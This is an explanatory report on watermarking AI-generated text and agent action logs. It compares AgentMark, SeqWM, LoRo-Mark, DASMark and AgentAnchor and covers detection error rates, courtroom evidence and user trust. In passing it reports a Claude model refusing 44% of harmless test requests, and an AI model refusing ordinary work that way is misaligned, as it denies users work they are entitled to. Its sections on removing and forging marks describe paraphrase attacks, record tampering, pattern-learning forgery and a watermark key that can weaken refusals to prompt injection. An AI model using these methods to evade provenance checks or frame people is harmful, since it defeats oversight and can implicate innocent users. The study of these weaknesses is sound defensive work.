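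The detector works out the digits of every word in a text and checks whether too many of them are ones. In unmarked text, about half the digits are ones, or 1.5 per word when there are three rounds. In this example, the winning word has 1.82 ones on average.

### How much text a mark needs

A difference that small can be detected only over many words. If every word offered as much choice as the one in the weather sentence, ten marked words would have about 18 ones among their 30 digits, but nearly one in five unmarked passages of that length would have at least as many. Two hundred marked words would have about 365 ones among 600 digits, and fewer than one in a million unmarked passages of that length would have at least that many.

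Most words offer less choice. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", which only "Mathematica" correctly completes. All eight entrants in the tournament would be "Mathematica", so the winner would give no information about the key. The same happens at many points in code. A factual passage therefore has to be longer than a story to give an equally reliable result.

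SynthID-Text itself shows only whether a text is marked. As a rough guide, it would take about 260 words, each chosen as freely as the one in the weather sentence, to detect most marked texts while wrongly flagging one unmarked text in a million. A company could also give each account its own key. It would then need about 500 such words to identify one account among 800 million with less than a 0.1% chance of any false match.

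A long report could therefore carry an account number without changing the average probability of any word. The company would have to check the text against 800 million keys, but it could reduce that work by encoding the number in the pattern more cleverly.

### Why a log of actions loses the watermark

Much of an agent's work leaves no prose behind. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that a text watermark loses its signal at two points. First, an agent may use many words to decide on one tool call, and the watermark mostly affects the wording rather than the decision. Then the platform usually discards the wording. The paper cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed only the agent's actions and not its reasoning.

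In a social media example from Huang and colleagues, a model might write "Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration", but the platform would record only that she bookmarked and tagged something. In the bug-fix example, the log might read "run tests, open file, edit file, run tests". Even if Claude had watermarked every sentence it wrote while planning those steps, none of those sentences would appear in the log.

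To mark such a log, the software has to influence which actions the agent takes or their order. This is riskier than choosing between "grey" and "overcast", because running tests before a change is not always as good as running them afterwards.

### How many bits a choice can carry

An agent's choice can carry information only if the agent might reasonably have done something else. If it has *n* possible actions with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the mark has to preserve those probabilities, the average number of bits per step can't exceed the entropy:

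*H* = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + … + *p*ₙ log₂(1/*p*ₙ)

A choice among four equally likely actions has 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits of entropy, so a 32-bit identifier would need at least 16 such steps. But often one action is much more likely than the others. If one has a probability of 0.9 and three others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is only about 0.63 bits, and the identifier would need at least 51 steps on average.

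The designer also has to allow for false matches. Each extra check bit halves the chance that an unmarked log will match by accident, so 20 of them reduce it to about one in a million. This brings the total to 52 bits, which takes 26 steps if each offers four equally likely choices, or about 83 if one choice is much more likely than the others. Recovering from missing records would take more steps.

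A very capable agent may therefore be harder to mark. If it nearly always picks the best next step and finishes quickly, it leaves fewer choices that can carry an identifier.

### AgentMark, step by step

Huang and colleagues' AgentMark tries to carry an identifier without changing how often the agent takes each action. They explain it with an agent that is booking a ticket:

1. The software asks the model to list its possible next actions with probabilities. It answers search 40%, book 25%, pay 15%, check in 12% and modify 8%.
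2. The software forms five groups. Search is alone in one group, search and book make up another, and so on until the last group contains all five actions. The groups have probabilities of 15%, 20%, 9%, 16% and 40%.
3. The key and the records of the task so far produce a number that picks a group. In the example it is 0.62, which selects the group of five.
4. The next two bits of the identifier are 01. The software scrambles them with the key to get 10, which is 2 in binary, and adds a keyed shift of 1. Counting from zero, position 3 in the group is "check in", so the agent checks in.
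5. A reader with the same key, records and probabilities can reconstruct the group. From "check in" they get position 3, subtract the shift and unscramble the result to recover 01.

Within a group, each action is equally likely. Search therefore gets 15% from the group where it is the only action, plus 10%, 3%, 4% and 8% from the other groups, which adds up to its original 40%. The other actions also keep their original probabilities.

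Each bit that AgentMark hides records whether the sum of several of the identifier's bits is odd or even. Each one gives an equation, and a decoder with enough of these equations can solve for the identifier, whichever of the agent's steps they came from.

The grouping loses some of the available capacity. In the ticket example, it carries about 1.6 bits on average, out of a theoretical limit of 2.1. If one action had a probability of 0.9 and three others shared the rest, the most likely action would be alone in its group 87% of the time and carry no bits. AgentMark would then average about 0.27 bits per step, against a limit of 0.63, and a 32-bit identifier would take about 120 steps, not counting any check bits.

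In tests with DeepSeek-Chat, AgentMark carried 1.19 bits per step (about 25 per task) on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 0.49 bits per step (about 5 per task) on ToolBench, where agents call online services. A 30-bit account number with 20 check bits would need about two ALFWorld tasks or ten ToolBench tasks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, which finished the ToolBench tasks in fewer than three steps on average, it would need about 24 ToolBench tasks.

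An agent could spread an account number over many tasks, but a short session would not have room for its own number. On ToolBench, Huang and colleagues used an 8-bit identifier, which can distinguish 256 agents or deployments but is far too small to distinguish a large company's users.

Their agents worked almost as well with the mark as without it. DeepSeek-Chat's success rate fell from 89.5% to 89.3% on the standard ALFWorld tasks and from 59.9% to 59.7% on ToolBench. When the researchers instead made half the actions more likely at each step, success on the same ALFWorld tasks fell to 78.8%, and successful runs took about 26 steps instead of 20. This suggests small changes to an agent's choices can add up over a long task.

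### What later designs change

Three later designs don't need AgentMark's record of the probabilities at every step.

**SeqWM**, from An and colleagues, ties the mark to the agent's last three actions. The software uses the key and those three actions to choose eight overlapping sets of favoured next actions, then makes an action more likely the more sets it belongs to. A reader with the key counts how often the agent took a favoured action, then repeats the count with 1,000 random keys. If the real key gives a much higher count than nearly all the random ones, the log probably has the mark. The reader doesn't need the original probabilities or a complete log, but learns only whether the mark is present.

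An and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on ToolBench, ALFWorld and a simulated version of Reddit. The mark was statistically detectable in all nine combinations of model and environment, with a p-value of 0.001 in eight and 0.010 in the other. They state that the agents remained as useful but report no task success rates.

Their settings give reason to doubt this. Before favouring any action, the software raises every probability below 0.2 to 0.2. If an agent gave one action a probability of 90% and three alternatives shared the rest, it would take that action only 60% of the time, even before the mark had any effect.

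*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a company check whether a suspicious service is reselling its agent under another name. The company sends the service a normal-looking request with a secret code hidden in details such as the budget or date. If the company's agent is behind the service, its software recognises the code and makes the agent perform a series of actions that spell out a copyright message. The agent's ordinary work, done for requests without the code, is not marked.

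The agent repeats the 104-bit message three times. With 64 possible actions, each step carries 6 bits, so the three copies take 52 steps. An ordinary task would rarely offer 64 sensible actions, but the agent isn't trying to complete a task at that point. Zou and colleagues recovered the message every time, even after replacing 5% of the actions.

The small model Qwen3-4B had identical scores on 300 ordinary tasks with and without LoRo-Mark. None of 10,000 normal requests set off the hidden response. The request needs enough room for the secret code, though, because with only 14 bits, about one request in 16,000 would set off the response by chance.

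LoRo-Mark can't trace a user who misuses an agent, because it identifies only the product. But it shows that a company can detect reselling without putting an identifier in its customers' work.

**DASMark** puts the mark in the sentence an agent writes before each tool call. The agent has already chosen its action by then, so the mark doesn't affect that choice. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Your Agent?*, trained a model to explain an action in two slightly different styles. One style followed by the other represents 0, and the reverse order represents 1. A second program reads the sentences to determine which style came first.

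Each bit takes two tool calls, so a 32-bit identifier would take 64. The retail tasks in the study averaged about 13 steps, enough for 6 bits. The mark is also lost if a platform keeps only the actions, and An and colleagues cite a survey in which most platforms do this.

Zhong and colleagues tested the model Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, retail and business-software tasks, each with four ways of handling the agent's memory. On average, they read 94.8% of the bits correctly. The abstract's figure of 98.5% matches one retail setting. If errors are independent, an average of 94.8% means all 32 bits of an identifier would be right only about 18% of the time, so DASMark would need error correction, which would take even more tool calls.

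| Design | Tasks in the designers' tests | Models | Payload | Detection | Success without → with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMark | Household tasks, online tools, social media | DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash | A number, 8 bits on ToolBench | All bits with full records | 89.5% → 89.3% (household), 59.9% → 59.7% (tools) |
| SeqWM | Household tasks, online tools, social media | Three small open-weight models | Mark present or not | p ≤ 0.010 in all nine combinations | Not reported |
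| LoRo-Mark | Calls to software tools | Mainly Qwen3-4B | 104-bit message, only in response to secret requests | 100% with 5% of actions replaced | 64.3% → 64.3% |
| DASMark | Telecom, retail, business software | Mainly Qwen3.5-9B | One bit per two tool calls | 94.8% of bits | 37.7% → 39.8% |

The AgentMark success rates are for DeepSeek-Chat, and the DASMark figures are averages over all 12 settings.

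### Independent tests of AgentMark

AgentMark did much worse when other researchers tested it. Zhong and colleagues compared it with DASMark and with KGW, an older text watermark that makes a secret set of words more likely. These are the average success rates over the four memory settings:

| Mark | Telecom | Business software | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 13.5% | 65.6% |
| DASMark | 34.0% | 14.3% | 71.3% |
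| KGW | 23.2% | 13.3% | 58.8% |
| AgentMark | 25.7% | 13.0% | 38.8% |

In the retail setting without memory, AgentMark cut the number of tasks the agent completed from 27 of 40 (67.5%) to 13 (32.5%). In the telecom setting without memory, the tasks the agent completed took about twice as many steps as usual.

Zou and colleagues also found that the number of responses that met the request fell from 193 to 165 across their 300 tasks with AgentMark.

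Both teams were promoting rivals to AgentMark, so they had little reason to find its best settings. They also used smaller models than Huang and colleagues did. But a drop from 27 successes to 13 is too large to dismiss as chance, and AgentMark's method may explain it.

AgentMark preserves the probabilities that a model gives when prompted to list them, but the model might have acted differently without that prompt. In the ticket example, the model gave "check in" a 12% chance although the user had only asked to book. An ordinary agent might almost always take its first choice, whereas an agent using AgentMark chooses according to the stated probabilities and so sometimes checks in.

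Occasional bad choices add up over a task. If an agent had an 8% chance of taking a damaging action at each of 13 steps, only about a third of its tasks would be free of damaging actions. An agent in a simulated kitchen can often go back and try another cupboard, but a retail agent that cancels the wrong order may not be able to undo the mistake.

Zhong and colleagues also confirmed that AgentMark depends heavily on its records. They read every bit correctly with the original probabilities, but only 11.6% to 70.5% of bits, depending on the setting, when they asked the model for the probabilities again. Outsiders who find a suspicious list of actions would therefore have little chance of reading the number, even with the key.

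### Changed answers and worse answers

A text watermark can change an agent's actions even if the AI company doesn't mark actions separately, because the model writes its tool calls as text too. Although choosing "grey" over "overcast" is harmless, choosing one file name over another may not be.

Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, reports tests of the SynthID-Text watermark on six models. The watermark changed whether some tool calls were correct. It also weakened refusals under prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The effects depended on the model and the watermark key. For some models, the watermark changed more behaviour than adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

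Lasso Security sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems. But it used the version of SynthID-Text meant to preserve the model's probabilities, which makes its results more relevant to Claude than the results for KGW.

Academic tests of text watermarks on agents give mixed results. KGW lowered success on the telecom and retail tasks, but it deliberately changes word probabilities. When Huang and colleagues combined AgentMark with the probability-preserving version of SynthID-Text, they found no loss in task performance and still detected the text watermark in 96.6% of cases on ToolBench. None of these tests measured whether the models still refused malicious instructions.

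Anthropic reports that it found no effect of marking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests. It also cites a controlled Google DeepMind study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. 404 Media objects that the people judging quality in this research were data scientists or users who have AI write for them, rather than people who care about writing. This research leaves a larger gap for agents, because a reader's opinion of an answer is weak evidence of whether a tool call was right.

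Anthropic's findings and Lasso Security's could both be correct. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and gets 900 right both with and without the watermark. The watermark could still have changed 60 results without changing the average, by turning 30 correct calls into mistakes and 30 mistakes into correct calls. Lasso Security therefore reports both the overall score and how often paired runs differ.

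Disagreement alone doesn't show that the watermark did harm. Two unmarked runs would also differ if they used different random numbers, and a user isn't entitled to any particular set. A fair test would first measure how much unmarked runs differ from each other, then check whether marked runs differ more or make more mistakes.

The key can affect whether a model follows a malicious instruction. Suppose a model given such an instruction has a 2% chance of starting its answer with "Sure" instead of refusing. In a three-round tournament, the digits might favour "Sure" in every round. It would then win if it appeared even once among the eight entrants, which happens about 15% of the time. With the opposite digits, it would almost never win. The average over all possible keys is still 2%, but a company doesn't use them all. If it used one key for every customer, an attacker who found a prompt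 with digits that favour "Sure" might be able to reuse that prompt against many of them.

This example assumes that one word decides whether the model refuses. Real refusals are usually more robust, but a company can still check for the problem by testing the key it plans to use on tool calls and prompt injections, instead of relying on average results across many keys.

A company could also switch the watermark off while the model writes tool calls. The European marking rule doesn't cover an agent's actions or source code, so the company could watermark the explanation in a pull request but not the commands. That would remove the direct risk to tool calls, though a watermark in the model's earlier reasoning could still influence which tool it chooses.

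## Whether marks can be found, removed or forged

A company that hides account numbers in its agents' work marks the work done for every honest user too. This is justified only if the numbers survive a determined misuser's attempts to remove them and don't lead to someone who did nothing wrong. Researchers tested both points in 2025 and 2026, mostly on open-source versions of the watermarks because companies give outsiders little access to their systems.

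### Marks on the user's computer and on the server

Anyone can take apart a program that runs on their own computer, which is how two developers found Claude Code's punctuation marker. Unusual characters in a model's output are also easy to spot. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's text in 2025 and that OpenAI explained them as a by-product of training. Anthropic promises that its text watermark adds no hidden characters. Outsiders can test that promise by examining the text character by character, and so far it has held.

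A watermark in the choice of words is much harder to find, because the company adds it on its own server.

LoRo-Mark reacts only to requests containing a secret code. Zou and colleagues put the check for the code, along with the keys, in the software around the model. Both would be well hidden on a company's server, but if the software ran on customers' own computers, as Claude Code does, customers could find the check and read the keys.

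### Watermarks that nobody can detect without the key

In theory, a company can make a watermark that is practically impossible to find from the text alone. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, sets out the idea. It defines a watermark as undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell marked responses from unmarked ones, even when the program can ask the model many questions of its choice.

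SynthID-Text does not meet this standard. In the weather example, the key raised the chance of "grey" from 50% to 82% after one run of words. A single response would not reveal this change. But if someone made the model complete the same sentence 1,000 times, it would write "grey" about 820 times, and it might do so far less often after a slightly different sentence.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid this by practically never using the same random numbers twice. Their software lets the model write normally until the response contains enough unpredictable words, then combines that text with the key to produce the random numbers for the words that follow. If the text contains 128 bits of unpredictability, it will almost certainly never come up again, however often someone repeats the question.

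The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography and on the key staying secret. Changing one word in the opening stretch spoils the random numbers that depend on it, so even a user who never finds the mark may destroy part of it by accident.

A company could use such a method to hide account numbers in its text for a very long time. Users would probably learn about them only from the company, a leak or a court case. An honest company could not use its text to prove that it was not hiding them.

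### Testing Claude from outside

Claude is a good case for checking whether outsiders can find a watermark in a commercial system, because Anthropic has announced the method but not the settings. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The test has the model copy a sentence ending in a run of digits and then add one of four words. If there is a watermark, the model should favour particular words after some digits, however the sentence begins. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark in Fable, although the same method detected SynthID-Text in an open model.

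The way SynthID-Text handles repeated text could explain this. It does not mark a run of words that it has already processed. If it also counts the user's prompt as processed, a model that copies digits from the prompt will produce an unmarked word at the point the test examines. When Desyatirikov made the open model's watermark count the prompt this way, the test stopped finding the watermark even though it was still active.

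A redesigned test avoided the copying. The model received a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and had to write it without spaces, followed by one of four fruits. Only the last digit varied. Changing that digit shifted how often Fable chose its most common fruit by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time.

That result was still inconclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of 59 points.

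Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added the watermark to both comparison models. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 to 47 points without any refusals, and its pattern closely matched Fable's. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's pattern. Reaching that conclusion took two rounds of testing even though the mark's existence and method were already public, and a secret mark of unknown design would be harder to find.

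A company that gives each customer a different key could trace text without adding a number to it. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test can determine whether a company does this. However, several customers might be able to test it by running Desyatirikov's method from their own accounts and comparing the patterns, which should differ if their keys do. Matching patterns would be some evidence of a shared key, though they could not rule out a second mark of another kind.

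### How detection falls when someone changes the text

Detectors miss a lot of marked text even when nobody has changed it. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, with a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text. The detector caught 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages. The European Code requires a watermark on text longer than 200 tokens. On code, the detector did barely better than guessing, and more than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Companies' own detectors may do better, but no company has published its error rates.

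Light editing usually leaves enough marked words to detect. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

Paraphrase and translation do much more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites 2025 tests by Liang and colleagues in which moderate paraphrasing cut the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought the rate below 30% for every method tested. Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of watermark does not survive translation.

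Tamim and Khan's own results were worse. Their SynthID-Text detector recognised only 6 of 30 marked texts before any change and gave inconclusive results for most of the others. A small language model then reworded the texts. The detector missed 58 of 59 rewordings of texts it had recognised, although an automatic check found that their meaning was close to the original. With the older KGW watermark, detection failed for all 100 rewordings.

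The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote something without AI, as Anthropic warns on its help page.

### Whether removal is always possible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that a strong watermark is impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the output much worse. A weak watermark only has to survive particular changes, such as copying and pasting or a few edits. The theorem makes two assumptions:

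- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a series of these changes soon leads to a wide range of other good answers.

A detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of the good answers to a question. An attacker who keeps changing a marked answer, and undoes any change that lowers its quality, will therefore probably end up with a good answer that the detector does not flag. The attacker does not need to know the key or the type of watermark.

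The new answer has to be as good as the old one but can have a different meaning. That is enough for someone who wants any convincing piece of disinformation, but less useful to someone who needs to keep one exact text.

The assumptions did not hold well in a later test. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested three older watermarks by applying up to 1,000 changes to each text. Language models could still match each changed text to its original, so the changes had not made the texts different enough. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% once human reviewers had rejected texts whose quality had dropped.

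Tamim and Khan also tested KGW, but their results were very different from this team's. The strength of the original signal probably explains much of the difference, since Tamim and Khan's detector recognised only 9 of 30 KGW texts before any rewording. When a text is longer or more strongly marked, rewording has to remove more evidence before the detector misses the mark.

The lower removal rates may rise with newer models. Harel-Canada and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improved.

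### Missing steps in a record of actions

Poor logging or tampering can remove steps from a record of an agent's actions. If the mark on each step depends on the step's number, one missing step shifts all the later ones, and the reader checks them against the wrong pattern. If 10 of 100 steps go missing at random, only about eight steps on average come before the first gap and stay readable, by the formula of An and colleagues. Their own mark depends instead on the previous three actions, so each missing step spoils at most four comparisons, and at least 57 of the original 97 survive.

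Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested another design, AgentAnchor. It hides an 8-bit number in an agent's choices to show which of 256 owners runs the agent. A checker can ask whether a record carries a particular owner's mark, or try to work out the owner from the record alone. These are the results for 50 simulated household tasks, and for ten groups of five records that the checker knew came from the same owner:

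| Change to the record | Owner's mark detected (of 50) | Right owner identified (of 50) | Right owner identified (of 10 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 37 | 10 |
| Moderate rewording of what the agent saw | 44 | 23 | 10 |
| Translation of what the agent saw into Spanish and back | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 30% of steps missing | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Second half missing | 33 | 4 | 10 |
| Steps in random order | 3 | 0 | 1 |
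| Session number removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Combining records helps a great deal when an agent has worked for the same owner many times, but it would not help trace someone who misused an agent only once.

Small losses in bit accuracy also matter more for longer numbers. Zhong and colleagues report that attacks reduced DASMark's bit accuracy from 98.5% to 95.2%. If errors are independent, the chance of reading a whole 32-bit number correctly falls from about 62% to 21%.

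### Forging an agent's record

Someone who can't read a mark may still be able to imitate it. An agent's records often pass through other companies' systems, such as an online marketplace or a gateway that relays requests. Rahaman and colleagues asked whether an observer who collected many marked records could learn which actions the mark makes more likely, then forge a record that appears to come from the same owner.

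Their simulated forger studied 200 marked records and altered 50 unmarked ones. The team kept the rest of the marking system the same and changed only what the secret pattern depended on:

| What the pattern depended on, besides the secret key | Forgeries that passed as the claimed owner's (of 50) | Forgeries attributed to that owner among 256 (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, as in AgentMark | 17 | 8 |
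| Previous three actions, as in SeqWM | 9 | 4 |
| Type of recent observations | 41 | 21 |
| Type of recent observations and a new session number | 1 | 0 |

The designs in the first two rows imitate how AgentMark and SeqWM choose their patterns, but they are not the complete systems. The third is the team's own design without the session number.

The session number makes the mark harder to forge because it changes the pattern each session. Suppose the mark makes a household agent more likely to check the table than the cupboard after opening the fridge. If the pattern depends only on what the agent has just seen, this preference returns in every session and a forger can learn it. With a new session number, the agent may favour the cupboard next time, so records of old sessions don't help the forger. The one forgery that passed could have done so by chance.

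This protection depends on the session numbers being new and genuine. When the forger had already seen records with the same session numbers, 44 of 50 forgeries passed and the checker attributed 25 to the owner. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the checker, or the marketplace where the session starts, could issue the numbers and keep a list of them.

AgentAnchor may also make agents worse at their work. At each marked step, it shifted an average of 38% of the probability from some actions to others. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the agents remained as useful as they were without the marks.

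Forgers can imitate text watermarks too. Rahaman and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that worked out a watermark's approximate rules by querying the model. It cost less than $50 and produced convincing forgeries more than 80% of the time on average. An and colleagues point out that another model can also pick up a watermark by training on marked text. A company that trained a model on Claude's answers might therefore find that the model's text tested positive for Claude's mark.

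### Genuine marks on altered text

A forger may not need to know anything about the mark. Suppose a programmer publishes an agent's explanation of a bug fix, whose wording hides her account number. Someone copies it, inserts a threat against the project's maintainer and posts it under a false name. Most of the words are unchanged, so the hidden number still identifies the programmer as the source. *DualGuard* (2025) describes such attacks, in which a genuine watermark survives after someone inserts harmful content, and proposes a second signal to reveal the tampering.

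Session numbers do not prevent this, because the original text came from a real session. Making the mark more robust can make the problem worse, because a mark that survives honest corrections will also survive malicious edits. A digital signature, by contrast, exposes any change to the text it covers, but it also stops matching when someone corrects a typing error.

The holder of the secret key can also forge a mark. In AgentAnchor, anyone with the key can produce evidence against any of the 256 owners. If an AI company used a similar mark to accuse a customer, the customer would have to trust that the company and its staff had not made or leaked the evidence. Nemecek and colleagues point to designs in which anyone can check a mark with a public key but only the holder of a separate private key can create one. These would let accused people check the result for themselves, but the company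 could still forge marks.

When a mark identifies a person, forgery matters more than removal. If a harasser removes an account number, the victim is usually no worse off than if there had never been one. If the harasser plants someone else's number, an innocent person may lose an account or face the police, and investigators may stop looking for the harasser. Forging a mark that means only "Claude processed this" mostly wastes the company's time.

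### False matches without a forger

Text without a mark can match one by chance. A detector's designers normally choose an acceptable rate of false matches and set the threshold to achieve it, but their calculation can be wrong. Tamim and Khan ran their SynthID-Text detector on 184 human-written texts paraphrased by a model without the watermark, and it flagged 10 of them (5.4%). This was a small test of one configuration, and their KGW detector flagged none of 237.

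Detectors that judge writing style can make far more errors when human text has been altered. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine of them to flag 1% of ordinary human text, and they flagged up to 98% of it after it had been altered. Watermark detectors look for a key instead of a style, so they may not fail in the same way. A company should still test its watermark detector on edited and translated human writing before relying on it.

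In records of actions, repetition makes the risk of a false match harder to estimate. If an agent repeats "run tests, edit file" 20 times, the reader gets nearly the same comparison 20 times. A simple formula would count these as 20 separate pieces of evidence and understate the risk. An and colleagues avoid this by using a comparison with random keys.

A checker can also detect a real mark but misread it. Across 2,970 checks on altered records, AgentAnchor named the wrong owner eight times, and each of these rare errors would have been a false accusation.

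### Ten true matches among 110

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false flags when used to search a large collection. Suppose investigators check ten million items for a suspect's account number, and the detector wrongly flags one item in 100,000, or about 100 items in total. If ten items really are the suspect's and the detector finds them all, only 10 of the 110 flags are correct, or about 9%.

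More generally, the share of flags that are right is:

*nd* / (*nd* + (*N* − *n*)*f*)

Here *N* is the number of items checked, *n* is the number that really are the suspect's, *d* is the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* is its false-positive rate. With *n* = 10 and *d* = 1, the result varies enormously:

| Items checked | False-positive rate | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are right |
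|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99.9% |

The second and fourth rows use the same detector. In the fourth, other evidence has narrowed the search to 1,000 items, so a match is much more likely to be correct. An investigator would badly mislead a court by saying that the detector is wrong only once in 100,000 times without mentioning how many items it checked.

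The formula covers chance matches but not deliberate forgeries. Rahaman and colleagues set their checker to accept at most one unmarked record in 1,000, yet it accepted between 18% and 82% of the forgeries when the pattern did not depend on a session number. The error rate on unmarked records is therefore a poor guide to how often an attempt to frame someone would succeed.

### What a mark can prove

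US federal courts consider whether a scientific method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it. Tamim and Khan judge that none of the three watermarks they tested met more than two of these criteria. They compare watermarks to bite-mark and hair comparison, which courts accepted for decades before reviews found that scientists had never properly validated them. Their tests are too small to establish how well Claude's detector would do, but the lack of published error rates would still be a serious obstacle to using its results in court.

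A match is good enough to use as a lead on which company to ask and which session to look up. A wrong match does little harm if someone checks it before acting. A match can also strengthen a case that already rests on other evidence.

A match alone should not be enough to close someone's account, reveal their name or charge them with a crime. It does not show that the text is unchanged or who was using the account. With a mark like Anthropic's, it also does not show that Claude wrote the text.

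The company's logs can resolve some of these doubts. In the programmer's case, they would contain the original explanation without the threat. If someone forged a record from scratch, the logs might contain no such session. If the match was a coincidence, the account's history would probably contain nothing similar. Someone independent should check the logs when the company has an interest in the outcome.

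But a user-level mark is most useful after the company has deleted its logs, when there is much less to check the mark against. The company could reduce this problem by keeping a short cryptographic fingerprint of each response after deleting the text. If the programmer had saved her copy of the response, she could show that it matched the fingerprint and didn't contain the threat. Without that copy, she might have no way to clear her name.

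## What hidden and disclosed marks do to user trust

Users might object to a mark because it is in their work, because nobody told them about it, or both. Announcing the mark would satisfy those who mind only the secrecy, but those who don't want their work marked at all would still object and might leave sooner. There is evidence of both objections, but it does not show which matters more to most users.

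### OpenAI's survey of its users

OpenAI asked its users about text watermarks more than three years before it introduced one. In April 2023, nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed said they would use the product less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. The Wall Street Journal reported this from internal documents in August 2024, and the software developer Willison (2024) quotes the passage. The question's exact wording does not seem to be public.

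Some of these users may not have felt strongly about watermarks but saw no reason to accept one if a rival's unmarked product was just as good. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*, OpenAI surveyed loyal users, and the watermark put them off mainly because it could reveal cheating and plagiarism. They feared being caught more than they feared surveillance. The survey asked about a watermark that users would know about, so it can't show how they would react to discovering a secret one.

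That same month, a survey OpenAI had commissioned found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The two results are compatible because the public was considering a tool for checking text in general, while ChatGPT's users were considering a watermark in their own text. A teacher who has ChatGPT write her reports might want the tool to check her students' essays but dislike having a watermark in her reports.

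OpenAI held the watermark back, and its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gave different reasons from those in the survey: people could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and it could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, before turning to text in October.

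OpenAI says it limited its automatic text watermark to the EU because it wants "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). A company worried by the 2023 survey might also choose this limit, because its rivals in the EU must mark their text too.

In the 2023 survey, 69% of users also expected technology for detecting cheating to lead to false accusations. OpenAI's test results give them some grounds for concern. A detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology. At that setting, a university that checked 1,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about ten. Changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17%, so a student who cheated could often avoid detection with some editing.

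### Experiments on covert data collection

Advertising researchers have tested the effect of secrecy more directly. Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015), in *Unraveling the Personalization Paradox*, showed people personalised advertisements and varied whether the company had collected their information openly or covertly. More personalised advertisements made people more inclined to click when the company had collected their data openly, but not when it had done so covertly. The researchers attributed the difference to a feeling of vulnerability.

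Disclosure does not make every practice acceptable, however. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Kim, Barasz and John told people how a company had chosen an advertisement for them. Interest in buying was about 24% lower when people were told that the company had tracked them on other websites than when they were told that it had used only their clicks on its own site. People were judging the practice as well as the company's honesty about it.

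These results apply only partly to agents. People lose nothing by ignoring an advertisement, but a programmer who gives up a coding agent may have to change how she works. She might therefore be angrier than the people in these experiments but less likely to leave. The experiments still suggest that Claude Code's punctuation marker would bother an affected user more than Anthropic's text watermark, because the marker covertly sent information about the user's computer, while the watermark contains nothing about the user.

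### When readers learn that AI was involved

Many users worry less about what the AI company learns than about what a client or teacher will think. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

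The last result is a reason to tell users about a watermark even if they will dislike it. A freelancer who knows her text is watermarked can tell her client that she used AI before anyone runs a check, but she wouldn't know she needed to if the mark were secret.

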